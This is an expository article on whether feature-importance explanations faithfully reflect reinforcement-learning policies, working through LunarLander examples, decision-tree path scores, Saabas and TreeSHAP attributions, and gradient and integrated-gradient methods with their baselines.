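# Faithfulness of feature-importance explanations for sequential decision-making agents

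## What does it mean for an importance score to be faithful to an agent's policy?

A feature-importance explanation gives each input of a trained model a number for how much that input mattered to an output. Many methods for producing these explanations were developed for classifiers, which label one picture or one loan application at a time. Researchers have since applied them to agents, programs that act in an environment step by step, and especially to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. People act on the numbers even though it is hard to know whether they reflect what the agent's decisions depend on. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a developer who uses an explanation to find out why a model made a mistake. If the explanation identifies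 the wrong input, the developer will fix the wrong thing.

### A lander with eight inputs

LunarLander is a small simulated task in which a program must land a spacecraft on a pad. Its reference page, Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, lists the eight numbers the program receives at every step: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, the tilt angle, the speed at which the tilt changes, and two yes-or-no values for whether each leg touches the ground. Each number is a state feature, and together they make up the state. The program then picks one of four actions: fire the main engine, fire the left side engine, fire the right side engine, or do nothing. The policy is the rule that maps the state to an action, or to a probability for each action. In most current work, it is a neural network.

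The environment gives a reward after every step. Getting closer to the pad and slowing down raise the reward, tilting lowers it, and each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 points, and each frame of firing a side engine subtracts 0.03. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. One run is called an episode, and it ends when the craft crashes, drifts out of view or comes to rest. A total of 200 points counts as solving the task.

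The return is the total reward the agent collects from a given step on, usually with later rewards discounted: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the lander is falling fast, and the agent's network estimates Q-values of 140 for the main engine, 75 and 70 for the side engines, and 60 for doing nothing. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value fires the main engine.

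An explanation method explains why the agent fired by giving each state feature an importance score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes these scores as a vector with one entry per input, so here it would be eight numbers, perhaps a large one for vertical velocity and a tiny one for the left leg. This is a local explanation because it concerns a single decision, while a global explanation covers behaviour over many decisions. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) also separates models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees, from black boxes that need a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after training and without changing the policy. Neural policies are black boxes in this sense.

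### The car that ignores colour

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an essay about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. They concede that nobody has a standard way to compare one "reasoning process" with another, so faithfulness has to be checked through the predictions that follow from an explanation. If a feature drives the decision, editing it should change the decision, and if it has no influence, editing it should change nothing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies this idea to language models by having an observer predict the model's answer to a nearby input, once with the explanation and once without it. A faithful explanation should improve the observer's predictions.

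Suppose a driving policy receives two inputs, the distance to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's colour, and brakes whenever the distance is under 20 metres, regardless of colour. The car brakes 15 metres behind a red van, and an explanation method gives colour an importance score of 0.9 and distance a score of 0.1 for that decision. Anyone who believes these scores will expect the car to stop braking if the van is painted white. The scores are unfaithful to the policy because the car would still brake behind a white van at that distance, but would stop braking if the van were 40 metres away.

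They are also rather convincing, since most people associate red with stopping. Jacovi and Goldberg call this quality plausibility and argue that it must be kept separate from faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions but learn nothing about how the model works.

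Some well-known evidence about agents does not test faithfulness by this standard. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, scored the pieces on a chessboard by their importance to a program's move and showed the resulting maps to forty club-level players. The players solved 72% of the puzzles with the maps and 57% without. The maps also agreed better than older ones with the pieces that three strong players had marked as important in 100 puzzles. These results suggest that the maps are useful and plausible, but neither involved editing a position to see whether the program's move changes as one would expect from the map.

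Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, ran that kind of test and found a large gap between how well explanations read and how well they predict a policy's actions. They trained three policies in the survival game Crafter, one that seeks diamonds, one that hoards items and one that avoids attacking monsters, and had a language model explain the policies' decisions in 41 scenarios. A second language model used each explanation to predict what the policy would do after each of five edits to the state. The researchers then ran the policy on the edited states. Explanations written without any checking scored 0.99 for fluency, but only 0.14 of their predictions were correct. Asking the model to reflect on its own draft raised that share to at most 0.18. Testing the draft's claims against the policy and dropping those that failed raised it to 0.46. These are shares of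 correct predictions, not of true sentences, and a vague explanation may be given easier tests than a bold one. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against judging faithfulness by how well an explanation reads.

A copy of a policy can choose nearly all the same actions while depending on a different feature. Suppose a driving policy brakes only when the vehicle ahead is close, and someone records 100 states, 50 with a close vehicle and 50 with a distant one. If 48 of the close vehicles and 3 of the distant ones happen to be red, a simple copy that brakes for every red vehicle picks the right action in 95 states. Such a copy is called a surrogate, and its surrogate accuracy is 95%. Many papers call this number "fidelity"; *ReShap* (2026), for example, defines fidelity as the percentage of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action. The term can mislead, because this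 copy has high fidelity even though it depends on color instead of distance. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that even a good copy provides an explanation of the approximation, not of the original policy.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. The answer depends on which changes one considers. Moving the van from 15 metres to 18 leaves the brake on, but moving it to 40 releases it, so the importance of distance depends on what one compares 15 metres with. Sarpong and Commey hold that no scoring method is free of such assumptions. Shanklin and colleagues trace disagreements between tests of faithfulness to what the evaluator takes the explanation to claim, which comparisons are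 relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. They prove that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

### What it can mean to "use" a feature

People disagree about what makes an importance score faithful partly because they mean different things when they say that a policy "uses" a feature. They may mean that changing the feature changes the action, that hiding it lowers the return, or only that knowing it helps an observer predict the action.

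An example from *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) shows how the three differ. A vehicle navigates by road signs that each show an arrow and a distance. It follows the arrow and ignores the distance. At the first junction the sign reads "right, 10 miles", but both roads lead to the destination and are equally long. At the second it reads "left, 2 miles", and a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map and ends the episode. The vehicle loses 1 point for every turn and earns 10 for arriving. Hiding a feature here means that the vehicle acts without it, and without the arrow it turns at random.

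| Feature | Does changing it change the turn? | Does hiding it lower the return? | Can an observer guess the turn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow, first junction | Yes | No, the return is 8 either way | Yes |
| Arrow, second junction | Yes | Yes, from 9 to 4 | Yes |
| Distance, either junction | No | No | Yes |

On this vehicle's route, "10 miles" always appears with a right turn and "2 miles" with a left, so the distance predicts the turn even though it has no effect on it. Whether the distance gets any credit depends on how a method fills in a hidden feature. Beechey and colleagues prefer to use values that occur together with the visible ones. Knowing the sign then raises the probability of the right turn from 0.5 to 1, and the arrow and distance share the credit equally, at 0.25 each. If a method instead draws the hidden value independently of the visible one, the distance gets exactly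 zero. Similarly, the function f(X₁, X₂) = X₁ does not depend on X₂, yet X₂ gets credit if it is correlated with X₁ and the method preserves that correlation. So the 0.9 for the red van need not come from a bug, since colour does carry information about braking where close vehicles are mostly red.

Beechey and colleagues justify their preference by noting that drawing values independently produces states that cannot occur, such as a sign reading "right, 2 miles", or in LunarLander a craft high above the pad with a leg on the ground. A policy's behavior in such states may have little to do with its behavior in real ones. They add that neural networks tend to depend on every input at least slightly, so features that deserve a score of exactly zero are rare outside contrived examples. These are good reasons to choose the changes carefully, but weaker reasons to say that the vehicle uses the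 distance. A reader who takes "uses" to mean "is influenced by" and edits the number on the sign will see the vehicle turn exactly as before. More generally, Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and that readers mistake these associations for effects.

Changing one feature at a time can still miss features that the policy uses. Beechey and colleagues also describe a vehicle that turns right if it reads either a right arrow or "10 miles". It still turns right when only one of them is hidden, so a test that removes single features would give both a score of zero, although the vehicle turns at random when both are hidden. A test can detect this redundancy only by hiding features together.

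When faithfulness means correctly predicting what happens when inputs change, a feature is important if changing it changes the agent's action, with an allowance for cases where another feature acts as a backup and keeps the action the same. It is also reasonable to ask about return or information, but a score that measures either one can badly mislead readers if it is labeled only "importance".

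### Why agents are harder to explain than classifiers

Apart from the return, none of this is specific to agents. At a single step, a policy looks like a classifier, taking in features and outputting a choice. General-purpose methods built for classifiers run on policies without much trouble, as Gajcin and Dusparic note, but the results are difficult to interpret.

An agent's outputs can mix two quantities that a reader wants to keep separate: how good the situation is and which action is best in it. In the earlier lander example, the Q-values were 140, 75, 70 and 60. If moving the craft further from the pad lowers all four by 40, the main engine is still the best action by the same margin. A method that scores position by the change in the chosen action's Q-value would report an effect of 40 points, even though the change in position did not affect the choice. Puri and colleagues found the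 same problem in chess. In one position, the program, playing White, makes a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but two earlier methods marked it as important because removing it makes White's prospects much worse whatever the move.

Some networks compute the two quantities separately. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced one with a stream for the value of the state and another for the advantage of each action, which is how much better or worse the action is than that value. In a driving game, the value stream responded to the road and the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream responded to little in the image when no car was ahead, since steering hardly mattered then. An importance map of the network's whole output would have blended what the two streams responded to.

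An agent's actions also affect which states it meets next, whereas the images in a classifier's training set don't depend on its earlier predictions. If a lander tilts left at one step, for example, it meets a different state at the next. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, count this loss of independent data among the reasons so little work on explanation had dealt with reinforcement learning. It matters for importance scores because nearly all of them need a set of states to average over or to draw replacement values from. Gajcin and Dusparic observe that reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent of the training set. If the states come from running the policy, a policy that always descends upright will supply hardly any tilted states, and it will be hard to tell from the scores how tilt affects its actions. The cause of a decision may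 also lie in the past. In one of Gajcin and Dusparic's examples, an agent in a grid world heads right because it picked up a blue key earlier and the blue lock is that way.

Delay is another complication. The lander loses 0.03 points as soon as it fires a side engine, but it receives the 100 points for landing safely only at the end of the episode. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that an important action may have no positive reward attached to it. The effects of changing an input also take time to appear, because the altered action leads to altered states, which lead to further altered actions.

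Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measured how much this matters for a simulated robot arm that works from two cameras, its own joint readings and a written instruction. They split each task into phases, replaced one kind of input during one phase, and let the robot continue to the end. In one group of cases, where a later input could partly make up for a lost earlier one, the arm's average deviation from its normal path grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres as the task went on. They then ranked the inputs by effect on task success and by effect on the immediate action, and removed the top-ranked inputs from each ranking. On a summary measure of lost success, the ranking by task success scored 0.810 and the ranking by immediate action 0.670, against 0.278 for a random order. The comparison covers one policy on 30 tasks, and it somewhat favours the ranking by task success because the test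 also measures success. The immediate change in action may still be a good guide to what drives that action.

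## How is importance added up along the path through a decision tree?

A decision tree picks an action by running a series of tests on the state. The first test is at the root node, and the result of each test determines the next node until the state reaches a leaf, which stores an action or a probability for each action. The nodes visited form the decision path. A tree for the lander might test whether the craft is falling fast and then whether it is tilting.

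Every step of a decision tree's calculation is visible, but scoring its features faithfully can still be difficult, because a path is a list of tests and an explanation needs one number per feature. Several methods turn the list into numbers, and they can give different results even for a path with only two nodes.

### Soft decision trees

An ordinary tree compares one feature with a threshold at each node and sends the state one way or the other. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a softer version whose weights can be adjusted gradually during training, like those of a neural network. Each node multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of going right:

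p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the state, w is the node's list of weights and b is a constant, the bias. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. The states where the total is exactly 0 form the node's boundary, and the probability gets closer to 0 or 1 the further a state lies from it. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the path to it.

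Such a tree can output either the average of what all its leaves store, weighted by the probability of reaching each, or only what the most probable leaf stores. Frosst and Hinton found averaging marginally more accurate, but it makes every output depend on every node. They chose the most probable leaf so that a decision could be explained by listing just the weights along one path and the branch taken at each node.

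Soft decision trees can be trained to copy neural networks. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 reached 94.5% accuracy when it learned from the correct labels alone and 96.8% when it also learned from a network's predictions. The network reached 99.2%. Researchers have since trained soft trees to copy policies. Such a copy may not depend on the same features as the original policy. That problem is separate from how to score a path through the tree, which one still has to decide even when the tree is itself the policy.

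### Three scores for one decision

*CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) sets out three ways to score feature importance for a single decision of a soft tree, and averages each score over the steps of an episode to get a global explanation. CDT stands for cascading decision trees, a variant in which one soft tree computes a few intermediate features and another picks the action from them.

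The simplest score is a plain sum of the weight vectors of all the nodes on the path, Σ wⱼ. The confidence-weighted sum first multiplies each vector by the probability of the branch taken at that node, Σ pⱼwⱼ. The last score is the gradient of the tree's output, ∂y/∂x, which measures how fast the output changes when a feature increases slightly.

The gradient is useful only if the output changes smoothly. If the tree uses only its most probable leaf, the output stays constant until a different leaf becomes the most probable, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The example below therefore uses the probability P of following the whole path. P equals the averaged probability of an action if the leaf at the end of the path always chooses that action and the other leaves never do.

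Suppose a state has two features, a speed of 1.5 and a tilt of 0.1, so x = (1.5, 0.1). The root has weights (2, 0), the next node has weights (0, 2), and neither has a bias. The root's total is 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the state goes right with probability 0.95. The next node's total is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the state goes right again with probability 0.55.

| Score | Speed | Tilt | More important feature |
|---|---|---|---|
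| Plain sum | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Confidence-weighted sum | 1.91 | 1.10 | Speed |
| Gradient of the path probability | 0.05 | 0.47 | Tilt |

One tree, one state and one decision give three different rankings. The reason becomes clear if the gradient is written in the same form as the sums. For a path that goes right at every node, it is

∂P/∂x = P · Σ (1 − pⱼ)wⱼ

and a node where the path goes left enters with a minus sign. So the confidence-weighted sum multiplies each node by pⱼ, and the gradient multiplies it by 1 − pⱼ. The first favours nodes whose boundary is far away, and the second favours nodes whose boundary is close.

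Ding and colleagues defend the confidence weighting by arguing that a nearby boundary gives less information about a state, since a small disturbance could push the state across it. This is a reasonable way to measure how firmly each test came out, but a strange way to measure what the decision depends on, because the decision depends heavily on any feature that could easily flip a test. In the example, tilt has to fall by only 0.1 to reach its boundary, while speed has to fall by 1.5. Anyone who uses the confidence-weighted sum to judge which small edit would change the path will pick the wrong feature.

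The gradient is accurate for small changes to a feature but can be misleading for large ones. Suppose we replace each feature in turn with a random value that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each replacement then has a 50% chance of crossing its boundary, so the plain sum's equal scores for the features look about right. As with the braking car, importance depends on which changes we consider.

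Ding and colleagues plotted the scores of three trees over an episode of LunarLander. They say the confidence-weighted sum and the gradient look similar because most branch probabilities on the path are close to 1. Their formulas don't support this explanation. When every pⱼ is close to 1, the confidence-weighted sum approaches the plain sum, while the gradient of the path probability shrinks towards zero. With probabilities of 0.99 at both nodes of the example, the confidence-weighted sum is (1.98, 1.98) and the gradient is about (0.02, 0.02). These are proportional only because the two probabilities are equal. With 0.99 at the first node and 0.999 at the second, the nodes still contribute almost equally to the confidence-weighted sum, but the first contributes ten times as much as the second to the gradient. The plots may well look similar for another reason, such as one feature having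 much larger weights than the rest.

Frosst and Hinton ran into the same shrinking gradient during training. Some nodes sent almost every input down the same branch, their gradients stayed very close to zero, and the tree stopped improving. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty that pushed each node to use both branches about equally.

### What the sums leave out

All three scores depend on the units of the features. Suppose the speed in the example is in metres per second, and someone rewrites the tree to take centimetres per second. The input becomes 150 and the weight becomes 0.02, so the tree gives the same probabilities as before. But the plain sum goes from (2, 2) to (0.02, 2), and the other two scores for speed also fall by a factor of 100.

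A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. Ding and colleagues did this when they trained trees directly by reinforcement learning, calculating the standard deviations from 3,000 episodes of a well-trained policy. The division makes the units comparable, but if that policy rarely tilts the lander, a tree that reacts strongly to tilt can still have a small weight for it.

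The signs of the weights are a bigger problem. Both sums add a node's weights in the same way whether the path goes left or right, but the signs of those weights depend on a convention. Frosst and Hinton let p be the probability of going right, while Ding and colleagues let it be the probability of going left. Switching conventions reverses the sign of every weight without changing what the tree does.

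Even with a fixed convention, the weights of nodes on the same path can cancel. Suppose a tree does nothing when tilt is between −0.2 and 0.2 and fires an engine otherwise. The root has weight 10 and bias 2, so it tends to send the state right when tilt is above −0.2. The next node has weight −10 and bias 2, so it tends to send the state right when tilt is below 0.2. At a tilt of 0, both branch probabilities are 0.88. The plain sum of the weights is 10 − 10 = 0, and the confidence-weighted sum is also 0, even though tilt is the only feature in the tree.

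If we reverse the second test, giving the node weight 10 and bias −2, and swap the two branches below it, the tree still does the same thing in every state. But the plain sum rises from 0 to 20, and the confidence-weighted sum is now 17.6. A score that can change this much while the behaviour stays the same can't represent that behaviour faithfully.

The gradient accounts for the turns, so it is the same for both versions. It is zero in both because the state is exactly in the middle of the safe band, where the path probability peaks. This is correct for a very small change in tilt, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that tilt doesn't matter, because the engine fires when the craft tilts by 0.5.

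The sums also omit the actions stored in the leaves. If both leaves below the tilt node in the worked example store the same action, tilt cannot affect the action on that path, yet the plain sum still gives it a score of 2. All of these problems come from adding up the weights. The list of tests that Frosst and Hinton offer as an explanation has none of these problems, because it keeps the direction of each turn and the leaf at the end.

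### Crediting each split with the change it makes

In an ordinary tree each node tests a single feature, so there are no weight vectors to add. Ando Saabas's method uses the tree's outputs instead. PyPI's *Package for interpreting scikit-learn's tree based model predictions* describes each prediction as the sum of a bias and one contribution per feature. The idea of splitting up individual predictions of tree models this way dates back to at least 2013, when *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* presented an approach for random forests, which combine many trees.

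*Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems* (Loecher and Qi, 2021) describes the Saabas method. For every node, the method computes the mean output over the training examples that pass through it. It then follows the decision path and, at each step, credits the tested feature with the change in that mean. If a feature appears several times on the path, the method adds its credits together. For a tree that picks actions, the output can be 1 for the action being explained and 0 for any other, so a node's mean is the share of its training states in which the tree picks that action.

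This method avoids the worst problems of the weight sums. Switching from metres to centimetres changes a threshold but doesn't change any of the means. The leaf's value affects the credits because it is the last mean on the path. The credits always add up to the difference between the tree's output and its overall mean. In an ordinary tree with the same safe band, tilt would therefore get the whole difference instead of zero.

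The credit each feature gets depends on the order of the tests. Suppose a tree fires the main engine only if the craft is both falling fast and near the ground. The two conditions are independent, and each is true in half of all states. Both are true now, so the engine fires. The tree tests speed first. The mean output is 0.25 over all states, 0.5 over states with a fast descent, and 1 at the leaf, so the Saabas method gives 0.25 to speed and 0.5 to height. A tree that tests height first makes the same decisions, but the method then gives 0.5 to speed and 0.25 to height.

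Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced TreeSHAP in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* to remove this dependence on a single order. It computes Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide credit among the features. If the features are revealed one at a time, each can be credited with the change in the expected output when it is revealed. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the engine example, speed and height each get 0.25 if revealed first and 0.50 if revealed second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.375. The Saabas method does the same calculation for only one order, the one in which the path happens to test the features.

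TreeSHAP finds the expected output when some features are hidden by moving down the tree from the root. At a node that tests a revealed feature, it follows the branch that the state takes. At a node that tests a hidden feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training examples went each way. Doing this separately for every set of features would double the work with each added feature, so TreeSHAP keeps track of all the sets in a single pass. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

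They also show that the Saabas method can lower a feature's credit when the model comes to rely on it more. In their example, a tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for someone with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The tree tests fever first, and for a person with both symptoms, the Saabas method gives 20 points to fever and 40 to cough. A changed model adds 10 points whenever there is a cough. Cough now matters more, so the new tree tests it first, but cough's Saabas credit falls from 40 to 25. Under TreeSHAP, cough's credit rises from 30 to 35.

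The bias grows with the depth of the tree. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) point out that when an output requires many conditions to be true at once, the Saabas method gives the tests near the root very little credit. With four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being true, the credits when all four are true are 0.06, 0.13, 0.25 and 0.50 from the root down, while TreeSHAP gives 0.23 to each. This is a particular problem because the usual training procedure picks the most informative test first, so the features near the root are likely to be the most important.

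### Limits of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP's scores can still depend on how the tree is structured. The engine example assumed that speed and height are independent. Suppose instead that they usually go together: both conditions are true in 40% of the training states, both are false in another 40%, only speed is true in 10%, and only height is true in the remaining 10%. The overall mean is now 0.4. If the root tests speed, revealing only speed gives an expected output of 0.8, because height is also true in 80% of fast descents. Revealing only height gives 0.5, because the algorithm averages over the root's two branches as if height carried no information about speed. Averaging over both orders gives 0.45 to speed and 0.15 to height. If the root tests height, the two scores are swapped, even though the two trees act identically in every state.

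*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) demonstrates the same failure on two trees that compute the same function, and notes that the Saabas method also has this problem. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove that it can occur when features are correlated and that even unlimited data need not remove it. They find this especially worrying when the tree stands in for a black box, since the explanation then depends on how the tree is built. TreeSHAP still guarantees that a feature's credit never falls when the feature contributes more, but it measures that contribution using expected outputs that depend on the tree's layout.

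Another version, interventional TreeSHAP, fills in the hidden features from a set of background examples, regardless of which features it has already revealed. It gives 0.3 to each condition on both trees, and its scores depend only on the tree's outputs and the background examples. It takes more computation and, as with the road signs, creates some combinations of inputs that never occur. The choice between versions matters a good deal for agents, because height, speed and tilt tend to vary together in the states a policy visits.

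Adding up importance along the path has one advantage over averaging across all feature orders, because it credits only features that the tree tested for this decision. Suppose a tree first tests whether a leg touches the ground. If a leg does, the tree fires a side engine when the craft is drifting; otherwise, it fires the engine when the craft is tilted. The three conditions are independent, each is true half the time, and all are true now. The path tests leg contact and drift but never tilt. The Saabas method gives drift 0.5 and the others zero. TreeSHAP gives drift 0.375 and tilt 0.125, although changing tilt alone would not change the action. Tilt gets credit because it would affect the action if no leg touched the ground. This is useful to someone asking about the policy more broadly, but misleading as a description of how the tree reached this decision.

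Loecher and Qi compared Saabas and SHAP scores on 164 classification datasets and found very strong correlations, both for random forests and for boosted trees, which add up many small trees. They report similar results for single classification trees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues provide some theoretical support, proving that for yes-or-no features the two methods agree in the limit of infinitely many fully grown random trees, which together test the features in every order.

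These correlations are weaker evidence than they sound. Loecher and Qi calculated one for each feature across the examples in a dataset, and it would be perfect even if one method always gave the feature half the credit the other did. They also say they had no ground truth for importance, so their results measure how well the two methods agree and can't show whether either is faithful. None of the datasets came from an agent. Still, the correlations are a good reason not to assume that the methods will differ as much in every tree as they do in the two-condition example.

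### Trees with memory and several agents

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *MIXRTs*, extended path scores to teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is within its range, so its best action may depend on something it saw earlier. An ordinary soft tree has no way to use this. Their recurrent tree therefore has nodes that combine the current observation o with a memory h carried over from the previous step:

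p = σ(wₒ·o + wₕ·h + b)

After each step, the tree computes a new memory by averaging a number stored at each leaf, weighted by the probability of reaching that leaf. It multiplies this memory by a list of learned numbers, one per action, to get its contribution to the agent's Q-values. A single tree could only give the highest Q-value to one of two actions, depending on whether its memory value is positive or negative, so each agent in the main experiments adds up the contributions of 32 trees of depth 3. A soft tree of depth 3 has seven decision nodes, so each action depends on 224 sets of weights, and reading the paths one by one is hardly practical.

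Liu, Zhu and colleagues multiply each node's observation weights by the probability of reaching that node and add the results, I(o) = Σ Pⱼwₒⱼ. This resembles Ding and colleagues' confidence-weighted sum, but it uses the probability of reaching a node instead of the probability of the branch taken from it. It has the same problems with units, signs and leaves, and it also omits the memory weights wₕ. If an agent retreats because of an enemy it saw two steps ago, the memory may determine every branch, but the scores will still attribute the retreat to features of the current observation.

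Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the scores pick out features the agents need. At every step they set a share of the features to zero, either those with the highest scores or those with the lowest, and let the agents play on. The table gives the percentage of battles won on three maps.

| Features set to zero | Three marines against three | Five units against five | Five marines against six |
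|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 63 |
| Lowest-scoring 10% | 97 | 100 | 42 |
| Highest-scoring 10% | 64 | 41 | 0 |
| Lowest-scoring 20% | 82 | 71 | 16 |
| Highest-scoring 20% | 13 | 3 | 0 |

The gap is large on every map, so the scores clearly carry some information about what the agents need to win. But a feature with a low score can still be used. On the hardest of the three maps, removing the lowest-scoring fifth of features cut the win rate from 63% to 16%. Removal sets features to zero, which the game also does when a unit is dead or out of sight, so part of the drop may come from agents acting as if an enemy had disappeared.

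During training, the method also uses another group of trees to give each agent a positive weight, and the weighted sum of the agents' Q-values estimates the value of their joint action. Liu, Zhu and colleagues interpret a larger weight as a larger contribution to the team. In one battle, two units that were fighting had weights of 0.23, and a third that had fallen behind had 0.16. But each agent adds its weight times its Q-value to the sum, so an agent with a small weight and a high Q-value can add more than one with a large weight. After training, each agent chooses the action with its own highest Q-value, without using the weights.

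## How do gradient and perturbation methods score the inputs of a neural policy?

Methods that explain a neural policy directly have to query the network, because it has no decision path along which to add up contributions. Gradient methods calculate how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. Perturbation methods replace part of the input, run the network again and compare the outputs. With both, the score depends on which output the method explains and on what replaces a missing feature.

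The best-known of these methods date from the 2010s, when several were developed for image classifiers, and they are still used. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses plain gradients and perturbations to check its key results on game-playing agents. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides most of the methods below as ready-made tools for agents that take a short list of state features as input, including one trained on LunarLander.

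### The gradient at a single state

The simplest score is the size of the gradient, often called Jacobian saliency:

Sᵢ = |∂f(s)/∂sᵢ|

Here s is the state, sᵢ is one of its features, Sᵢ is that feature's score and f is the output to be explained. A small change δ in sᵢ changes f by about Sᵢδ. The method compares the state only with nearly identical states, so it never removes a feature. For an image, the formula gives one number per pixel, and a heat map of these numbers is called a saliency map. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows such maps for a driving game, with the state value as f in one map and the advantage of the best action in the other.

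Gradients take little compute, but the small input changes they describe may not make sense. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) object in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that following the gradient tends to turn a realistic image into an unrealistic one. In LunarLander, each leg sensor reads either 0 or 1, so its gradient describes the effect of a reading such as 1.01, which the sensor can't produce.

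Gradients also approach zero when a policy chooses an action with probability close to 1. Suppose a policy fires the main engine with probability σ(4v), where v is the speed of descent and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the soft trees. At v = 0 the probability is 0.5 and the gradient is 1. At v = 2 the probability is 0.9997 and the gradient is 0.0013. The score for speed is about 750 times smaller in the fast descent, even though the probability is close to 1 because of the speed. As with the soft trees, the gradient is accurate for small changes in the input but can be misleading about large ones.

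One remedy is to explain the number that goes into σ, the logit. Here it is 4v, and its gradient is 4 at every speed. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses logits for this reason when it explains classifiers. A policy with several actions needs more care. Its network usually outputs one logit z per action, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(zₐ) / Σ exp(z_b), with the sum over all actions b

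Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so a single logit can have a large gradient with respect to a feature that has no influence on the policy. Using the difference between two actions' logits avoids both this problem and the vanishing gradient.

Robot policies often output a movement instead of choosing from a list, so there is no action probability to explain. *STAR* (2026) holds the direction of the robot's movement fixed to get a single number, then calculates the gradient of that number with respect to each pixel. If that number is the length of the movement along the fixed direction, the map shows which pixels would make the arm move further the same way. It can miss pixels that only steer the arm, because even a 10-degree turn shortens the movement along the old direction by only 1.5%.

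### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with vanishing gradients by adding up gradients along a line. The line starts at a reference input s′, the baseline, and ends at the actual input s:

IGᵢ = (sᵢ − s′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(s′ + α(s − s′))/∂sᵢ dα

Integrated gradients gives each feature a share of the difference in the network's output f between a state s and a baseline state s′. The output can be the probability of the chosen action, its logit or a Q-value. A feature is treated as missing when it is set to its baseline value. In practice, one computes the gradient of f at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points between s′ and s, averages the results and multiplies each feature's average by the feature's change from s′ to s. The scores of all features add up to f(s) − f(s′), a property called completeness,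 so comparing the computed sum with this difference shows whether enough points were used.

In the engine example, with a baseline of v = 0, the integrated gradient for a speed of 2 is 0.9997 − 0.5, or about 0.50. This is much more informative than the gradient of 0.0013. With a baseline of 1.5, where the policy is already almost certain to fire, the score falls to 0.002. With a baseline of −2, where the craft is rising, it is 0.999. All three scores are correct, but each measures the change from a different baseline.

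Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. Such a baseline is hard to find for a policy. The probabilities of the lander's four actions always add up to 1, so they can't all be near zero. Setting all eight features to zero describes a craft hanging motionless and upright at the height of the pad with neither leg touching the ground, so this input still contains a signal.

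A zero baseline also gives a score of zero to any feature whose current value is zero. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. If the distance is zero, so is the score, whatever the gradient. Suppose a policy fires the main engine only when the craft is upright. When the craft is upright, its tilt is 0, the same as the baseline, so tilt scores zero even though the decision depends on it.

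An average state is a popular alternative baseline, but it also gives little importance to inputs whose values are close to the baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests explanations on a chaotic system with three variables. With the system's mean state as the baseline, all three variables get little importance near the centre of the system's range. According to the paper, a mean state may also never occur, which is common when there are many variables. For example, a lander's average state over an episode might have a leg-contact value of 0.2, when the real value is always 0 or 1.

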